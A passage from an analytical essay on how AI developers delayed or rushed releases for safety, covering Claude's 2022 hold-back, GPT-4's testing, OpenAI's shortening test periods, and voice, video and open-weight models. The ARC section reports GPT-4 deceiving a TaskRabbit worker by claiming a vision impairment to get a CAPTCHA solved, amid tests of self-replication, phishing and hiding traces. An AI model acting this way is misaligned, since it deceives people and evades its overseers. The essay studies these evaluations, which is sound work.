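Money may have influenced both the start and the end of the delay. After the April funding round, Anthropic had no urgent need for revenue. That changed on 11 November, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which had supplied $500 million of its funding, went bankrupt. Anthropic did not have to return the investment, but it could no longer expect more from its largest backer. ChatGPT, released nineteen days later, showed that chatbots could attract users and investors. By early 2023 Anthropic was reportedly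 trying to raise another $300 million, and partners including the software company Notion and the question-and-answer site Quora were testing Claude. Amodei attributes the change of course to the race, but Anthropic's finances would have given it good reason to start selling its model anyway.

### What the delay cost

Perrigo thinks the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and Amodei says it "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI". ChatGPT had more than 30 million users after two months. OpenAI then made a $10 billion deal with Microsoft, more than thirty times what Anthropic was seeking at the time.

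These figures measure the value of ChatGPT's success, which Anthropic might not have matched by launching first. It was less well known than OpenAI and had less computing power. A cautious first release, such as paid access for developers, might have attracted as little public attention as GPT-3 did in 2020.

Anthropic also could not have known in the summer of 2022 that it was giving up anything so valuable. OpenAI's own staff expected little from ChatGPT. "None of us were that enamored by it," its president, Greg Brockman, told Forbes. The loss Anthropic expected is better evidence of how much it was willing to give up for safety than the loss it actually suffered, and the expected loss was surely much smaller.

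In October 2023 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, published a report on costly signals, which are statements or actions that show an organisation's intentions because it would suffer a loss if it did not follow through. The report's case study of language models treated the delay of Claude as such a signal, showing that Anthropic was willing to avoid the frantic corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to have set off. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report, sat on OpenAI's board, and Altman's objections to the passage contributed to the dispute that led the board to dismiss him briefly that November. The delay's obvious defect as a signal was that Anthropic did not explain it publicly until it was nearly over. It later helped Anthropic's reputation, as many people concerned with AI safety took it as proof that the company put safety before money. Some came to believe that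 Anthropic would release only second-best models.

The commercial damage did not last, at least outside the consumer market. Brown says it was unclear whether Anthropic would succeed until Claude 3.5 Sonnet became popular with programmers in 2024. In May 2026 Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $47 billion, and Fortune (2026) wrote that the company seemed to have gained an edge over OpenAI. The recovery took about two years and depended on later models, so it does not show that waiting in 2022 carried little commercial risk.

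### What the delay achieved

Amodei estimates that "probably the world gained a few months". This assumes that Claude would otherwise have come out well before ChatGPT and had a similar effect. The 104 days Anthropic took to formally launch Claude after ChatGPT's release allow a rough check of the first assumption. The table compares an immediate launch with one that needed the same preparation time.

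| Decision to launch | Preparation | Claude's launch | Lead over ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2022 | none | 1 June | 6 months |
| 1 June 2022 | 104 days | 13 September | 2½ months |
| 31 August 2022 | none | 31 August | 3 months |
| 31 August 2022 | 104 days | 13 December | none; ChatGPT is first by two weeks |

The rows without preparation are unrealistic for a public chatbot, given what Brown says about the servers, although Anthropic could have offered Claude to a small group sooner. That leaves a gain of between zero and two and a half months. If rumours about Claude also brought forward ChatGPT's release, the net gain was smaller and could even have been negative.

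It is also doubtful that anyone made much use of the extra time. Anthropic used it for research, publishing a study of red-teaming in August and introducing Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, in December. It might have done much of this work even if it had launched Claude, though a company of 50 people would have had less time for it. Governments, schools and other outsiders could not prepare for a chatbot that most of them had never heard of.

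Public attention came only with ChatGPT, which Perrigo credits with alerting regulators to dangers that Amodei had worried about for years. By July 2023, Amodei was testifying about them in the US Senate. If that attention was useful, an earlier launch of Claude might have brought it sooner.

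## The months between GPT-4's training and its release, August 2022 to March 2023

OpenAI was holding back a stronger model when it launched ChatGPT. It had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, around the time Anthropic decided not to launch Claude, and released it on 14 March 2023, the day Claude came out. GPT-4 was a large advance over GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 scored in the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom 10%.

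Most of the evidence about this period comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a long report on the model's risks and the company's work to reduce them. OpenAI wrote there that it spent six months on "safety research, risk assessment, and iteration" before the launch, and that fear of a race was one of the reasons.

### Six months or eight

Early readers of the system card quoted the same sentence with "eight months" in it, and a reference page titled *GPT-4* still quotes it that way. OpenAI seems to have changed the figure to six months soon after publication. The current version also has a footnote that is missing from the early quotations. It adds that some safety work began before those six months, such as tests on copies of the model saved partway through training.

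Both figures can describe the same period. OpenAI began preparing for release in early August, a little over seven months before the launch, and counting August and March as whole months gives eight. The lower figure may cover only the retraining. In its launch announcement, quoted in Willison (2023), OpenAI mentions "6 months iteratively aligning GPT-4".

"Finished training" almost certainly refers to pre-training, since the system card describes much more training after that date. The six or eight months therefore include the post-training that any chatbot needs before it can be sold, so neither figure measures a release delay.

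### The outside experts

In August 2022 OpenAI began recruiting outsiders to look for faults in GPT-4, and it eventually had more than 50. Their fields included chemistry, biological and nuclear risks, computer security, disinformation, law, education and healthcare. OpenAI acknowledged that most had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that its selection probably favoured risks that academics and AI companies already worried about.

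The experts found the purely pre-trained model hard to use, so OpenAI gave them GPT-4-early, a version with some training in following instructions, and later versions with some of the safety training. OpenAI called the released model GPT-4-launch. In each round of testing, the experts reported a problem and OpenAI retrained the model or changed a filter.

The weapons experts found that in some cases GPT-4 saved them several hours of research compared with ordinary search engines, with no loss of accuracy, mainly by finding obscure public information and explaining it to a non-specialist. But many answers were too vague, impractical or wrong to be useful, and the experts could not get the model to design new biochemical substances. The security specialists found that it could explain some weaknesses in short pieces of code but was poor at writing programs to exploit them. The *Bulletin of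 the Atomic Scientists* article "What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things" (2023) points out that most people who had tested ChatGPT for dangerous answers had seen only the public version, with its safety training in place. OpenAI's testers saw what the model could do without most of that training.

Some of GPT-4's outside testers spoke to the Financial Times (2023) afterwards. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations, had not expected such detailed instructions when she asked how someone might attack military computer systems. She and other security testers also found that the model's answers became considerably safer during the test period. This evidence is useful because it comes from people outside OpenAI who used the model at different stages.

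### The test of autonomous replication

OpenAI also gave early access to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR. ARC wanted to know whether GPT-4 could get money and computing power and copy itself without human help. A model that could do this might be very hard to shut down.

ARC put GPT-4 inside a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then investigated whether this program, running on a rented server with a little money and an account with a language model service, could earn more money, set up more copies of itself and protect itself from failures. The tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, installing another language model on a new server, and hiding its traces.

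In the best-known example, the model needed to pass a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep programs out. It asked for help from a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The model, which had been told to reason out loud, wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

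Despite this success, ARC concluded that the versions it tested were ineffective at replicating on their own. The test had two serious limits. ARC could not train the model further for the task, as someone intent on misusing it might. It also never had the final version, which could take in longer texts and was better at solving problems, both of which were relevant to the earlier versions' weaknesses. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement about GPT-4-launch would require ARC to test that model and train it further, but released GPT-4 without either step. The tested versions fell well short, which was reassuring, and the exercise gave both organisations practice, but it did not check the safety of the product that people received.

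### Teaching the model to refuse

OpenAI's main method of post-training was reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward-based method that Anthropic was also using for Claude. It made GPT-4 much safer, but the model still answered some harmful requests, particularly where the instructions to human raters had been vague, and refused some harmless ones. OpenAI therefore added a further reward. A copy of GPT-4 followed written rules to classify each answer, for example as a refusal in the right style, an evasive refusal, forbidden content or an acceptable reply. The model in training earned a reward for properly refusing requests known to be harmful and for not refusing requests known to be safe. To teach it the difference, OpenAI had its models rewrite forbidden requests into permitted ones that looked as similar as possible.

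OpenAI also tried to train GPT-4 not to make things up. The model listed the false statements in its answer, rewrote the answer without them and checked it again, up to five times. OpenAI then used the first and last versions as examples of a worse and a better answer. It also used answers that ChatGPT's users had reported as false, so at least some of this work took place after ChatGPT's release on 30 November.

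OpenAI also trained separate classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to detect new kinds of forbidden content in users' requests and the model's responses. It used GPT-4 to help define these categories and label examples, which made new classifiers quicker to build. Staff could then warn, suspend or ban users who kept breaking the rules. OpenAI had also removed much of the erotic text from the pre-training data, but it must have done so before this period began in August.

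### What changed between the early and the released model

Nearly all of the many measurements in the system card compare the released GPT-4 with GPT-3.5. Only one gives a figure for an earlier version of GPT-4.

| Measurement | Compared with | Result for released GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions | An earlier version | About 60%, up from 30% |
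| Answering requests for forbidden content | GPT-3.5 | 82% less often |
| Following OpenAI's policy on sensitive requests, e.g. about medicine or self-harm | GPT-3.5 | 29% more often |
| Toxic text on a standard set of prompts | GPT-3.5 | 0.73% of the time, down from 6.48% |
| Avoiding false statements about the world | GPT-3.5 | 19 percentage points better |
| Avoiding invented details when working from a given text | GPT-3.5 | 29 percentage points better |

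GPT-4 was safer in these respects at release than GPT-3.5, which OpenAI already sold. The comparisons cannot isolate how much of the improvement came from the months after August, because GPT-4 also had better pre-training.

To compare GPT-4-early with GPT-4-launch, OpenAI mostly published pairs of answers to the same request, which it said it had chosen to illustrate particular problems. GPT-4-early offered ways to kill many people with one dollar and named websites for buying unlicensed guns. GPT-4-launch refused both requests. In other pairs, the problem was only partly fixed. When asked for a program to rate people's attractiveness by race and gender, GPT-4-launch warned that the topic was subjective and might be controversial, but still wrote the program. Users could also still get around refusals with carefully worded requests, known as jailbreaks. The months of work clearly made harmful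 answers harder to get, but OpenAI did not publish how often GPT-4-early gave them, which would be needed to measure the change.

### Acceleration risk and the forecasters

In a short section of the system card, OpenAI introduced the term "acceleration risk" for the dangers that racing would lower safety standards, that bad habits would spread between developers, and that powerful AI would arrive sooner.

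OpenAI recruited forecasters, chosen for their records in forecasting competitions, to predict how the timing, publicity and commercialization of GPT-4's release would affect concrete signs of acceleration in AI development. Two of the changes they expected to reduce acceleration were a delay of a further six months and quieter publicity than GPT-3 had received. OpenAI did not publish the signs or the probabilities, so it is unclear how large an effect the forecasters expected.

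OpenAI did not visibly follow either suggestion. On publicity, it replied that recent releases had shown the limits of a quiet launch when people can easily try a new ability. It presumably meant ChatGPT, which it had presented as a modest research preview. That is a fair reason to expect little from a quiet launch, but one would also have had little downside. Instead, OpenAI made a teaser video for GPT-4, and GeekWire noted that two senior Microsoft executives appeared in it.

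OpenAI gave no reason for rejecting the longer delay. It may have thought a second six months would bring too little benefit, or it may have been unwilling to accept the drawbacks of waiting. The section on acceleration describes the forecasting as experimental, which would justify treating the predictions with caution, though OpenAI did not make that argument.

OpenAI may also have slowed its competitors by keeping GPT-4's method secret. It had published GPT-2's method while withholding the model, but it sold access to GPT-4 without disclosing the model's size, hardware, training data or the amount of computing used. OpenAI gave both "the competitive landscape" and safety as reasons. Such secrecy lengthens the imitation time, but a company with no interest in safety would have had the same competitive motive for it. The technical report also contained encouraging news for rivals. OpenAI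 had predicted parts of GPT-4's performance from models trained with no more than a thousandth of the computing, which suggested that a developer could estimate how well a large model would perform before spending heavily on it.

The forecasters also examined relations between countries. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 would affect these mainly by raising demand for competing products abroad. It listed government innovation policies and the movement of knowledge between scientists among the factors that could speed up a race, but did not describe any resulting change to the release.

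### ChatGPT in the middle, and Bing before the end

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, roughly halfway between GPT-4's training and its release, reportedly in part because its executives feared that a rival would release a chatbot before GPT-4 came out. The launch did far more to start a race than holding back GPT-4 did to prevent one. Large technology companies had been slow to release chatbots because they feared scandals and lawsuits, but those fears deterred them much less once ChatGPT was popular. On the day GPT-4 was released, *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4* (Guzman, 2023) described it as "the latest salvo" in a competition.

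OpenAI's concern about acceleration may still have been sincere. ChatGPT used an older kind of model that was already on sale to developers, and OpenAI's staff expected little from it. The launch may also have protected GPT-4's timetable, because executives who were worried about being upstaged could release the older model and leave the newer one with the testers. ChatGPT then supplied data for GPT-4's safety training. But from December onwards, OpenAI could no longer realistically aim to avoid a race, and could at most hope not to speed it up.

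OpenAI shared GPT-4 with Microsoft, its largest investor, in the summer of 2022. On 14 March 2023, Microsoft confirmed that the new chatbot in its search engine, Bing, had been running an early version of the model for five weeks, GeekWire reported. Members of the public had therefore been using a GPT-4 model since 7 February, while OpenAI was still working on its own version.

The Bing chatbot called itself Sydney, its internal code name, and told Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, that it loved him and that he was unhappily married. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI and Microsoft raced to reassure the public. OpenAI had reportedly advised Microsoft beforehand that the chatbot was not ready. Bing's faults show what could happen when a company put GPT-4 in front of users with less preparation, but they are not a direct measure of what OpenAI's version was like in February, because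 Microsoft had fitted the model to its search engine in its own way.

Microsoft may have released GPT-4 even earlier, to users in India. Fortune found a complaint posted on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT's release, in which a user said a Microsoft chatbot had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed". Users in India had apparently been talking to Sydney. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises a later investigation by *The New Yorker*, which reported that the chatbot was GPT-4. The magazine also reported that Microsoft went ahead against OpenAI's advice and without clearance from the companies' joint safety board.

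The evidence on the Indian test is mixed. Al-Sibai, in *Microsoft Admits to Testing Deranged Bing AI Long Before Officially Launching It*, quotes Microsoft as saying that Sydney was an old name for a chat feature "based on earlier models". That could mean models older than GPT-4 or early versions of it, and Microsoft may have changed the model during the tests. Microsoft has also written that the joint board reviewed GPT-4, but has not made clear whether the review came before or after any users in India had it. If *The New Yorker* is right, some of the public had the model within about three months of the end of pre-training, and OpenAI had not held the one partner that also had it to the same caution.

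### Was GPT-4 ready to release any earlier?

The case that OpenAI really delayed GPT-4 for safety rests on work a company would hardly need to do to sell a chatbot, such as testing for autonomous replication, consulting nuclear experts and forecasting how the release might accelerate AI development. OpenAI could probably have sold GPT-4-early, which already followed instructions, in the autumn of 2022. A less careful company might have done so and fixed the worst faults as they appeared.

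The rival reading is that these months were ordinary post-training. The pre-trained model was difficult even for experts to use, and the training that taught it to refuse also taught it to be helpful, follow instructions and make fewer mistakes. OpenAI's staff did not separate the two purposes, and Fortune (2023) reported their explanation of the period under the heading "Six months of fine tuning for safety and ease-of-use". The experts and ARC could also have tested the model while OpenAI improved the product, so their work may not have delayed the release.

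Post-training did not make GPT-4 much more knowledgeable. OpenAI found that the pre-trained and post-trained versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of its exams. But the training mattered for answering users' own questions, which is what people choose a chatbot for. On 5,214 prompts from real users, human judges preferred the released GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's 70.2% of the time. OpenAI did not run the same comparison with GPT-4-early, which would have helped to show how saleable that version was.

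The timing of the final tests favours the rival reading. OpenAI ran adversarial tests on GPT-4-launch on 10 March, four days before release. It had tested similar versions earlier, but there is no sign that it was holding back a finished model, as it had with GPT-2.

Two other dates allow a rough estimate of the delay. The *New York Times* report on ChatGPT's origins described GPT-4 as nearly ready in mid-November 2022, after months of testing and fine-tuning. If a less cautious company would have released it then, the delay was about four months. Microsoft released a version on 7 February 2023, five weeks before OpenAI did. The delay was therefore plausibly between five weeks and four months, with the remaining time spent on work that OpenAI needed to do anyway. Four months is a high estimate, because "nearly ready" may have meant that several months of ordinary work remained. The five-week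 estimate assumes that OpenAI could have accepted a chatbot like Bing's.

OpenAI spent longer on GPT-4's post-training than it had to, and a substantial part of that work concerned safety, but the claim that it delayed the model by six or eight months for safety is too strong.

### How far ahead OpenAI was

When GPT-4 came out, it was well ahead of rival models with published results. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, it scored 86.4%, and OpenAI listed the best comparable result from another developer's language model as 70.7%. On a test of writing short computer programs, GPT-4 scored 67.0%, compared with 26.2% for the best such model. Systems built or tuned for a single test came closer, and one beat GPT-4 at answering questions about a passage of text.

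The first rival roughly as capable as GPT-4 was Google's Gemini Ultra, which Google announced on 6 December 2023 and released on 8 February 2024. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus followed on 4 March. These dates fit Epoch AI's finding that GPT-4 led public models for about a year.

| From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's release, 14 March 2023 | Gemini Ultra's release, 8 February 2024 | Almost 11 months |
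| GPT-4's release, 14 March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus's release, 4 March 2024 | Almost 12 months |
| End of GPT-4's pre-training, August 2022 | Google's announcement of Gemini Ultra, 6 December 2023 | About 16 months |

OpenAI's lead over public models was about 11 months. Its lead over rivals' internal models was at most 16 months, because Google must have had Gemini Ultra for some time before announcing it. If Google took as long as OpenAI to go from pre-training to release, it finished pre-training in July 2023, and OpenAI's lead over internal models was also about 11 months.

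OpenAI could not have known this in the winter of 2022. It could see that published models were much weaker, and it knew roughly how much computing power GPT-4 had needed, which only a few companies could afford. But Google had the money, the chips and many of the best researchers, and had a record of building models it did not release. The reported fear in November that a competitor would release a chatbot first suggests that OpenAI's executives did not feel they could wait a year. But that fear concerned products, and a rival could have launched a popular chatbot without a model as capable as GPT-4. By March, with Google hurrying to respond to ChatGPT, a cautious estimate of the lead might have been only a few months.

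In hindsight, OpenAI could have followed the forecasters' advice and still been first. A further six months would have moved the release to mid-September 2023, almost five months before Gemini Ultra came out. If GPT-4's release sped up Google's work, the margin would have been wider, because delaying GPT-4 would have delayed Gemini Ultra too.

Delaying GPT-4 until September would still have hurt OpenAI. Its best public model would have been GPT-3.5, which scored 70.0% on MMLU. Google's PaLM 2 came out in May and Anthropic's Claude 2 in July, and both scored about 78%. OpenAI would have kept its lead internally, but its customers could have got better models elsewhere. Microsoft would also have had to take GPT-4 out of Bing, because otherwise its customers would still have had access to the model during the delay.

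### What ended the wait, and what it cost

OpenAI gave its safety reasons on the day it released GPT-4, so they were not embellished later, as some accounts of Claude's delay may have been. But in August 2022 it published no standard that GPT-4 had to meet, and the system card describes the release as a balance between reducing risk, allowing useful applications and learning from use. Nobody outside the company can say which result, if any, made the release acceptable on 14 March but not a month earlier.

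No rival's model forced OpenAI to release GPT-4 when it did. Claude, a weaker model, came out on the same day, too late to have caused a release that OpenAI had already prepared. According to the *New York Times*, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT it was planning to release GPT-4 in early 2023, and it did so. Neither the race that followed ChatGPT nor the forecasters' advice seems to have moved the release by much. If fear of acceleration had determined the timing, the events of that winter would probably have led OpenAI to release GPT-4 earlier or later than planned.

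OpenAI's lead therefore mattered mostly because it let the company delay the release. Testers could work through the autumn because nobody else had a model like GPT-4 on sale, and through the winter because ChatGPT was already winning users with an older model. The delay postponed income from GPT-4, including any OpenAI might have earned between February and March, while Microsoft was using the model in Bing, but OpenAI kept its lead. Google and Anthropic needed almost another year to match GPT-4, and by then OpenAI had sold it to businesses and to ChatGPT's paying subscribers.

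## Shorter leads and shorter testing periods, 2023 to 2025

GPT-4's lead ended in early 2024, and no developer has led for as long since. On 8 March 2024, Willison counted several models that could compete with GPT-4, up from none a month earlier. The Decoder points out that the improvements from one leading model to the next have also become smaller since then.

From 2023 to 2025, OpenAI gave its testers less time with new text models, which is consistent with developers becoming less careful as their leads shrink. But in the same years it held back a voice cloner and a video generator for longer than it had held back GPT-4.

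### How far the gap closed

Chatbot Arena is a website that rates AI models by having people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *Technical Performance* (2025), a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly report on AI, gives the differences between these ratings.

| Models compared | Earlier difference | Later difference |
|---|---|---|
| First and tenth | 11.9% (previous year's report) | 5.4% (early 2025) |
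| First and second | 4.9% (2023) | 0.7% (2024) |
| Best closed and best open-weight | 8.04% (January 2024) | 1.70% (February 2025) |

Epoch AI's scores show that leads had become short by 2025. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April with a score of 147.1. Google's June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 146.2, and xAI's Grok 4 equalled o3 on 9 July, twelve weeks after o3's release. The margins of error are several points wide, so Google may have already caught up in June.

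### The dispute over Claude 3

Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, released on 4 March 2024, overtook GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index. Many people concerned with AI safety were dismayed because they believed Anthropic had promised not to advance the frontier of publicly available models.

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, had thought the company had an explicit policy against advancing the frontier. Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, then described a conversation with Amodei in late October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Branwen came away thinking that Anthropic would build the strongest models it could for safety research but release only "second-best models", waiting for a competitor to raise the public standard before catching up. An executive of FTX, another early investor, reportedly had the same impression.

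Anthropic's staff denied that this had been a commitment. One employee, who joined in 2023 after years in AI safety circles, had hardly heard of the idea before Claude 3. The employee wrote that colleagues had certainly talked about timing releases carefully, but always as general thinking about strategy. Others told a critic of the company that it might have been a working priority a couple of years earlier.

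Anthropic's behaviour before March 2024 fits either account. It withheld Claude in 2022, and the versions it released in 2023 were weaker than GPT-4. Its *Core views* contained no promise about future releases. No written commitment has become public, and Branwen was recalling a private conversation 17 months after it took place, when Moskovitz had already spoken. Still, at least two investors and a writer got the same impression from Anthropic's leadership when the company needed money and goodwill. Amodei probably gave that impression, whether or not he meant it as a promise. If Anthropic had simply changed its strategy, it could have said so when it released Claude 3, but it did not.

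### What "race dynamics" covers

Critics said that releasing Claude 3 was bad for "race dynamics". The phrase conflates several ways one company's release might make another less safe. The other company might test its next model less to release it sooner. It might move people and computing power from safety research to capabilities research. Or it might make faster progress by learning from the new model, without becoming less careful.

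One participant in the forum debate considered what would happen to testing if Claude 3 caused OpenAI to release its next model three months early. OpenAI would have to cut those months from pre-training, post-training, safety tests or product development. It could hardly shorten training, since the new model had to beat Claude 3, so safety tests and product work would be most at risk. But the participant doubted that Claude 3 would have much effect, because it was not far enough ahead to alarm OpenAI. Rivals also had little to learn from it, as Google had already published similar results for Gemini Ultra.

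Anthropic's defenders argued that a company with a leading model can set safety practices that others copy. Their main example was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework three months later. But Anthropic's best model was clearly weaker than GPT-4 at the time, so the example suggests that a company can influence its rivals' policies without having a better model.

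### A week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o, which handles text, images and speech, on 13 May 2024, ten weeks after Claude 3 Opus. It was the company's first big chance to apply the Preparedness Framework. According to a Washington Post investigation reprinted in the Sun Journal, testers squeezed the framework's evaluations into one week. Three people familiar with the matter said safety staff had felt pressure to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders, and one of them said, "We basically failed at the process." The company had sent invitations to a launch party before the tests began.

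A member of the preparedness team told the newspaper that a week had been enough to complete the tests, though the timing was tight. The team had foreseen the problem in April and agreed with OpenAI's leaders that, if the tests turned up anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. Staff rehearsed the tests and had human evaluators ready in several cities. They also warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results, that it would have little time. The team member said that they did not want to do it that way again.

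Staff had expected GPT-4o to pass, and there is no sign that it should have failed. With the fallback plan, a bad result would not necessarily have delayed the launch, so there was one less reason to ignore it. But the plan did not help with faults that take more than a week to find.

### Days instead of months

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers just days with its newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) notes that the newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the tests. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who thought the company should be getting more cautious as its models became more powerful.

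The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises two further complaints. OpenAI had promised to train models further on specialised data to find out how much they could help a determined misuser, but had done this only with older, weaker models. It also tested checkpoints (versions saved before training was complete) instead of the models it released. ARC's earlier test of GPT-4 had both weaknesses, despite the longer testing period.

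OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests faster and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Four days after the newspaper's report, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described a growing set of automated tests that could keep up with more frequent releases, and slower expert studies to check that the tests measured the right things.

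Automation works well for tests made up of fixed questions, since a computer can run thousands of them overnight, but it works less well for red-teaming, where people look for faults that nobody has yet written a test for. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find ways to get more out of it. Testers with more time can raise that bound before release.

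### Did competition shorten the tests?

Comparing six months with a few days exaggerates how much testing periods shrank. GPT-4's six months included much of its post-training, and OpenAI was developing many of its tests for the first time. The few days are the time some testers had with a nearly finished o3. OpenAI had announced o3 on 20 December 2024, almost four months before releasing it, so these testers had only days partly because of when OpenAI gave them the model.

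Some people involved did blame competition. The Financial Times's sources said OpenAI wanted faster releases to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. A similar report about GPT-4o is weaker. Awesome Capital (2024), a blog that reposted a TechCrunch article, repeats Fortune's claim that OpenAI rushed the model's first demonstration to draw attention away from Google's developer conference that week. Even a company with a year's lead might rush a demonstration to compete for publicity.

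While the leads were shrinking, OpenAI also learned to improve models by training them to reason at length, sometimes without a major new training run. This let it release models more often, and a model that differs little from its predecessor needs less testing. The company was also becoming more commercial. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, estimated that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people working on the safety of very advanced AI remained (Fortune, 2024). Jan Leike, who co-led the Superalignment team on long-term safety, resigned days after GPT-4o's launch, complaining that products had taken priority over safety. OpenAI then moved the team's work to other parts of the company.

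That looks like the diversion of resources that critics of Claude 3 had feared, but competition can't easily explain it, because the change began while OpenAI was far ahead. The company's internal conflict had reached a crisis in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and no other model yet matched GPT-4.

Reports cover only three of OpenAI's models, and automation, release frequency, staffing and competition all changed between them. Competition probably shortened the tests, since people involved said so, but the evidence does not show by how much.

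### Voice Engine

OpenAI built Voice Engine in late 2022. Given some text and a 15-second recording of a person, the model produces speech that closely resembles that person's voice. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) describes how the company used the model without letting the public clone voices. In September 2023, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a spoken mode, and in November it began selling developers six preset voices, each based on a professional actor. It also began testing voice cloning privately with a few partners.

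OpenAI next planned a trial with up to 100 developers. The Japan Times (2024) reported that the company cut this to about 10 after hearing from policymakers, industry experts, educators and artists. On 29 March 2024, OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) presented the model to the public and explained why it was not on general release. OpenAI worried about impersonation, particularly in an election year. It urged banks to stop identifying customers by voice, and wrote that any wide release should include a check that speakers had agreed to have their voices copied and a list of prominent people whose voices users could not copy.

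OpenAI had no lead in voice cloning when it reduced its trial. The start-up ElevenLabs had made cloning available 14 months earlier, when it released a voice generator on 23 January 2023. Futurism reported that a little over a week after the release, ElevenLabs was dealing with a growing number of misuse cases.

The restriction has also lasted. In December 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced wider access for business customers that OpenAI considered eligible. As of late 2026, OpenAI still limits cloning from recordings to eligible customers and requires a recording of the speaker giving consent, but any developer with an account can create a voice from a written description.

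OpenAI could not keep voice cloning from fraudsters, because they had other tools, but it could avoid giving them its own and use the preview to warn banks and governments. The restriction probably did little harm to its business, because preset voices are enough for most spoken products.

### Sora

OpenAI previewed Sora, which makes videos from written descriptions, on 15 February 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman took requests on social media that day to show that the company had not just picked its best results. Subscribers got access on 9 December, almost ten months later.

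Axios' *OpenAI, Google and Runway race to generate AI video* (2025) notes that the start-up Runway released a video tool in 2023, but Sora's samples were longer and steadier. In June 2024, Runway's Gen-3 Alpha and Kling, from the Chinese company Kuaishou, came much closer to Sora. Tarantola blames Sora's delays for letting both reach the market first.

| Capability | Rival products | OpenAI's preview | OpenAI's release |
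|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning a voice from a short recording | ElevenLabs, January 2023 | 29 March 2024 | Selected customers only |
| Video from text | Runway, 2023; Gen-3 Alpha and Kling, June 2024 | 15 February 2024 | 9 December 2024 |

OpenAI's lead in video lasted about four months after the preview, and the company waited another six months to release the model. Safety was only part of the reason for the delay. Kevin Weil, the chief product officer, said that OpenAI had to perfect the model, deal with safety and impersonation, and find more computing power (quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO*). OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024) describes the released version as a new and much faster model. The February model was probably too slow and expensive to sell, which suggests that much of the ten months went to ordinary development.

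OpenAI did use some of the time for safety. Outside experts on disinformation and illegal content tested Sora, and the released version put visible watermarks on videos by default and blocked sexual deepfakes. Only a small pilot group could upload pictures of people. As with Voice Engine, OpenAI released the model while withholding its riskiest feature. By then, many rivals made better clips than Sora, in the view of Digital Trends.

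### Why speech and video waited longer than text

OpenAI waited longer to release its voice cloning and video models than text models that were still among the best, even though it was behind in selling voice cloning and had lost its advantage in video by the summer. Having a lead therefore does not explain the difference in waiting times.

GPT-4o allows a closer comparison because it combined text and speech in one model, and OpenAI faced the same competitors in both. OpenAI released the text features after a week of tests, but it limited the audio to preset voices and delayed the new spoken mode for months. A spokesperson told the Washington Post that the company had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work, although Altman later also blamed a shortage of computing power for slow releases.

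The most likely explanation is that OpenAI had less to lose by waiting, because its business depended on its text models, while voice cloning and video were sidelines. The harms were also easier to foresee. Fraud using a cloned voice has an obvious victim, who may be able to find out which company's product made the voice. It is much harder to say what another month of testing a text model would prevent.

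### The open-weight model of 2025

OpenAI also delayed a text model when it had no lead. In the spring of 2025 it promised to publish the weights of a new language model, something it had not done since GPT-2. In June Altman postponed the release because of an unexpected research result unrelated to safety. On 11 July, with the release due the following week, he postponed it again to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. He pointed out that OpenAI could not take the weights back after publishing them.

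Someone who has a model's weights can train it to stop refusing harmful requests. The Preparedness Framework therefore recommends that OpenAI do this training itself before it publishes weights. OpenAI trained the larger of its two new models, gpt-oss-120b, to be as useful as possible for biological weapons and hacking, and concluded that the retrained model still fell short of the framework's threshold for high risk. The Financial Times's sources had accused the company of neglecting this kind of test. OpenAI released both models on 5 August, about three weeks later than planned.

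During those three weeks, on 25 July, the Chinese company Alibaba released a new version of its open-weight model Qwen3. Epoch AI scores it at 145.0 and gpt-oss-120b at 140.6, though the margins of error overlap. OpenAI continued its tests even though a competitor had released a model that was probably better, so this delay did not depend on a lead. The delay was also short and cost OpenAI little money, because the company earned its money from closed models and released a much stronger one, GPT-5, two days after gpt-oss-120b.

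### The clause on less careful rivals

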